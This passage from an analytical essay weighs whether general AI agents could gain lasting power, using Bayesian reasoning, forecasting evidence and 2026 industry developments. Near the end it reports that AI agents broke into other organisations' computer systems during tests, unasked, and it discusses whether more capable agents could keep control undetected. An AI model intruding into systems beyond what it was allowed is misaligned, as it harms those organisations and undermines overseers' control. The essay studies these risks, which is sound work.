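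The number of agents matters as well as their ability. Grace compares a stone-age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the world. The American has more power because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. One agent slightly more able than von Neumann couldn't have made it quick either. But a company with enough chips can run many thousands of copies of an agent, and Grace thinks AI systems will probably coordinate and absorb written knowledge better than people do.

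Some tasks also have little room for improvement. Grace gives the example of forks, which are already nearly as good as they can be. Competitive tasks have more room, but the gains may cancel out, because a superhuman prosecutor would face a superhuman defence lawyer. The gains cancel out only if both sides have the same AI at the same time, which depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

### How much should the cases change anyone's mind?

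Someone who is unsure can compare two views. On the bottleneck view, outside obstacles would keep even a general agent's power modest. On the agency view, the narrow systems stayed harmless because they weren't agents, and a general agent could become very powerful. Bayes' rule says how much an observation should shift belief between them. If someone thinks the two views equally likely beforehand, then after seeing some evidence E,

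chance of the bottleneck view = P(E | bottleneck) / (P(E | bottleneck) + P(E | agency))

where P(E | bottleneck) is the chance of seeing E if the bottleneck view is right, and likewise for agency.

Under both views, chess engines were very unlikely to gain power outside chess. If the chance that they would gain none was 99% under the bottleneck view and 97% under the agency view, then seeing this outcome raises the probability of the bottleneck view only from 50% to 50.5%. Ten such cases would raise it to 55% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the agency view explains all ten in the same way. Even with independent cases, it would take 54 to reach 75%.

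The table repeats the calculation for other observations, each starting from 50%. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Observation | Chance on the bottleneck view | Chance on the agency view | Belief in the bottleneck view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines gained no wider power | 99% | 97% | 50.5% |
| AlphaFold brought no detectable rise in early drug tests | 80% | 60% | 57% |
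| People stopped improving the play of chess engines | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections (hypothetical) | 10% | 60% | 14% |

AlphaFold's record is weak evidence against the view that intelligence is the main obstacle in medicine, because people who hold that view should have expected more from it. But they can reply that choosing a drug target also takes intelligence, and AlphaFold doesn't choose targets. Chess fits Gwern's account, in which people drop out as machines improve, because humans no longer help engines play better. Narayanan and Kapoor already treated chess as an exception, so it should change their view less than the table suggests.

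Forecasting and persuasion are better tests, because Narayanan and Kapoor made definite predictions about both. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted the same for forecasting events such as elections, especially against teams with simple software, which they think are already close to the limit that chance sets on any forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes this, arguing that evolution had no reason to make people good at forecasting tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so better tools will make people better too.

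The evidence so far is incomplete. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares forecasts by people and by AI, found that language models beat the median member of the public but trail the best human forecasters by about 20%. On a straight-line projection, they would catch up around mid-2027. If they then stop improving, that would support the idea of a limit near the best human level. If they move well ahead of the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about a skill that matters in politics, business and war.

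A 2025 study found that GPT-4 won short debates against people more often than not when it had some personal details about its opponents. That counts against the general idea that people are hard to beat at persuasion, but it doesn't test the exact prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in an online debate.

### What general agents did in 2026

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the leading American AI companies would begin automating large parts of their own research. It also forecast that within a year or two each company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still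 supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the figure is better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact share.

General models have also earned money much faster than most of the narrow systems did. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed people, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September, compared with revenue of just over $20 billion for 2025. If these figures are right, each company's annualised revenue was higher than Jane Street's revenue in its record year. That weakens the claim that general AI has to spread slowly, at least among customers who can start using it at once.

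But revenue isn't profit, and both companies spend enormous sums on chips. The money also belongs to the companies. As Grace points out, AI systems don't collect wages, so an AI doesn't become richer or more powerful by doing valuable work for its owner.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No chess engine could have done that, so the agency view is right that general agents have means that narrow systems lacked. Such agents also sometimes use those means in ways nobody asked for.

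An agent that breaks into a system may still fail to keep control of it, though. The companies traced the intrusions to their agents, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the public accounts don't describe any agent that kept money or computers after people found it. This is reassuring about the agents of 2026, but less so about more capable ones, which might be harder to find.

Lasting power would need an advantage that survives other people's attempts to copy it or take it away. The owners of general models have not yet shown that they have such an advantage either, since the best open models trail theirs by only a few months. ChatGPT, which started the boom, has been on sale for less than four years, while Google has led search advertising for more than twenty.
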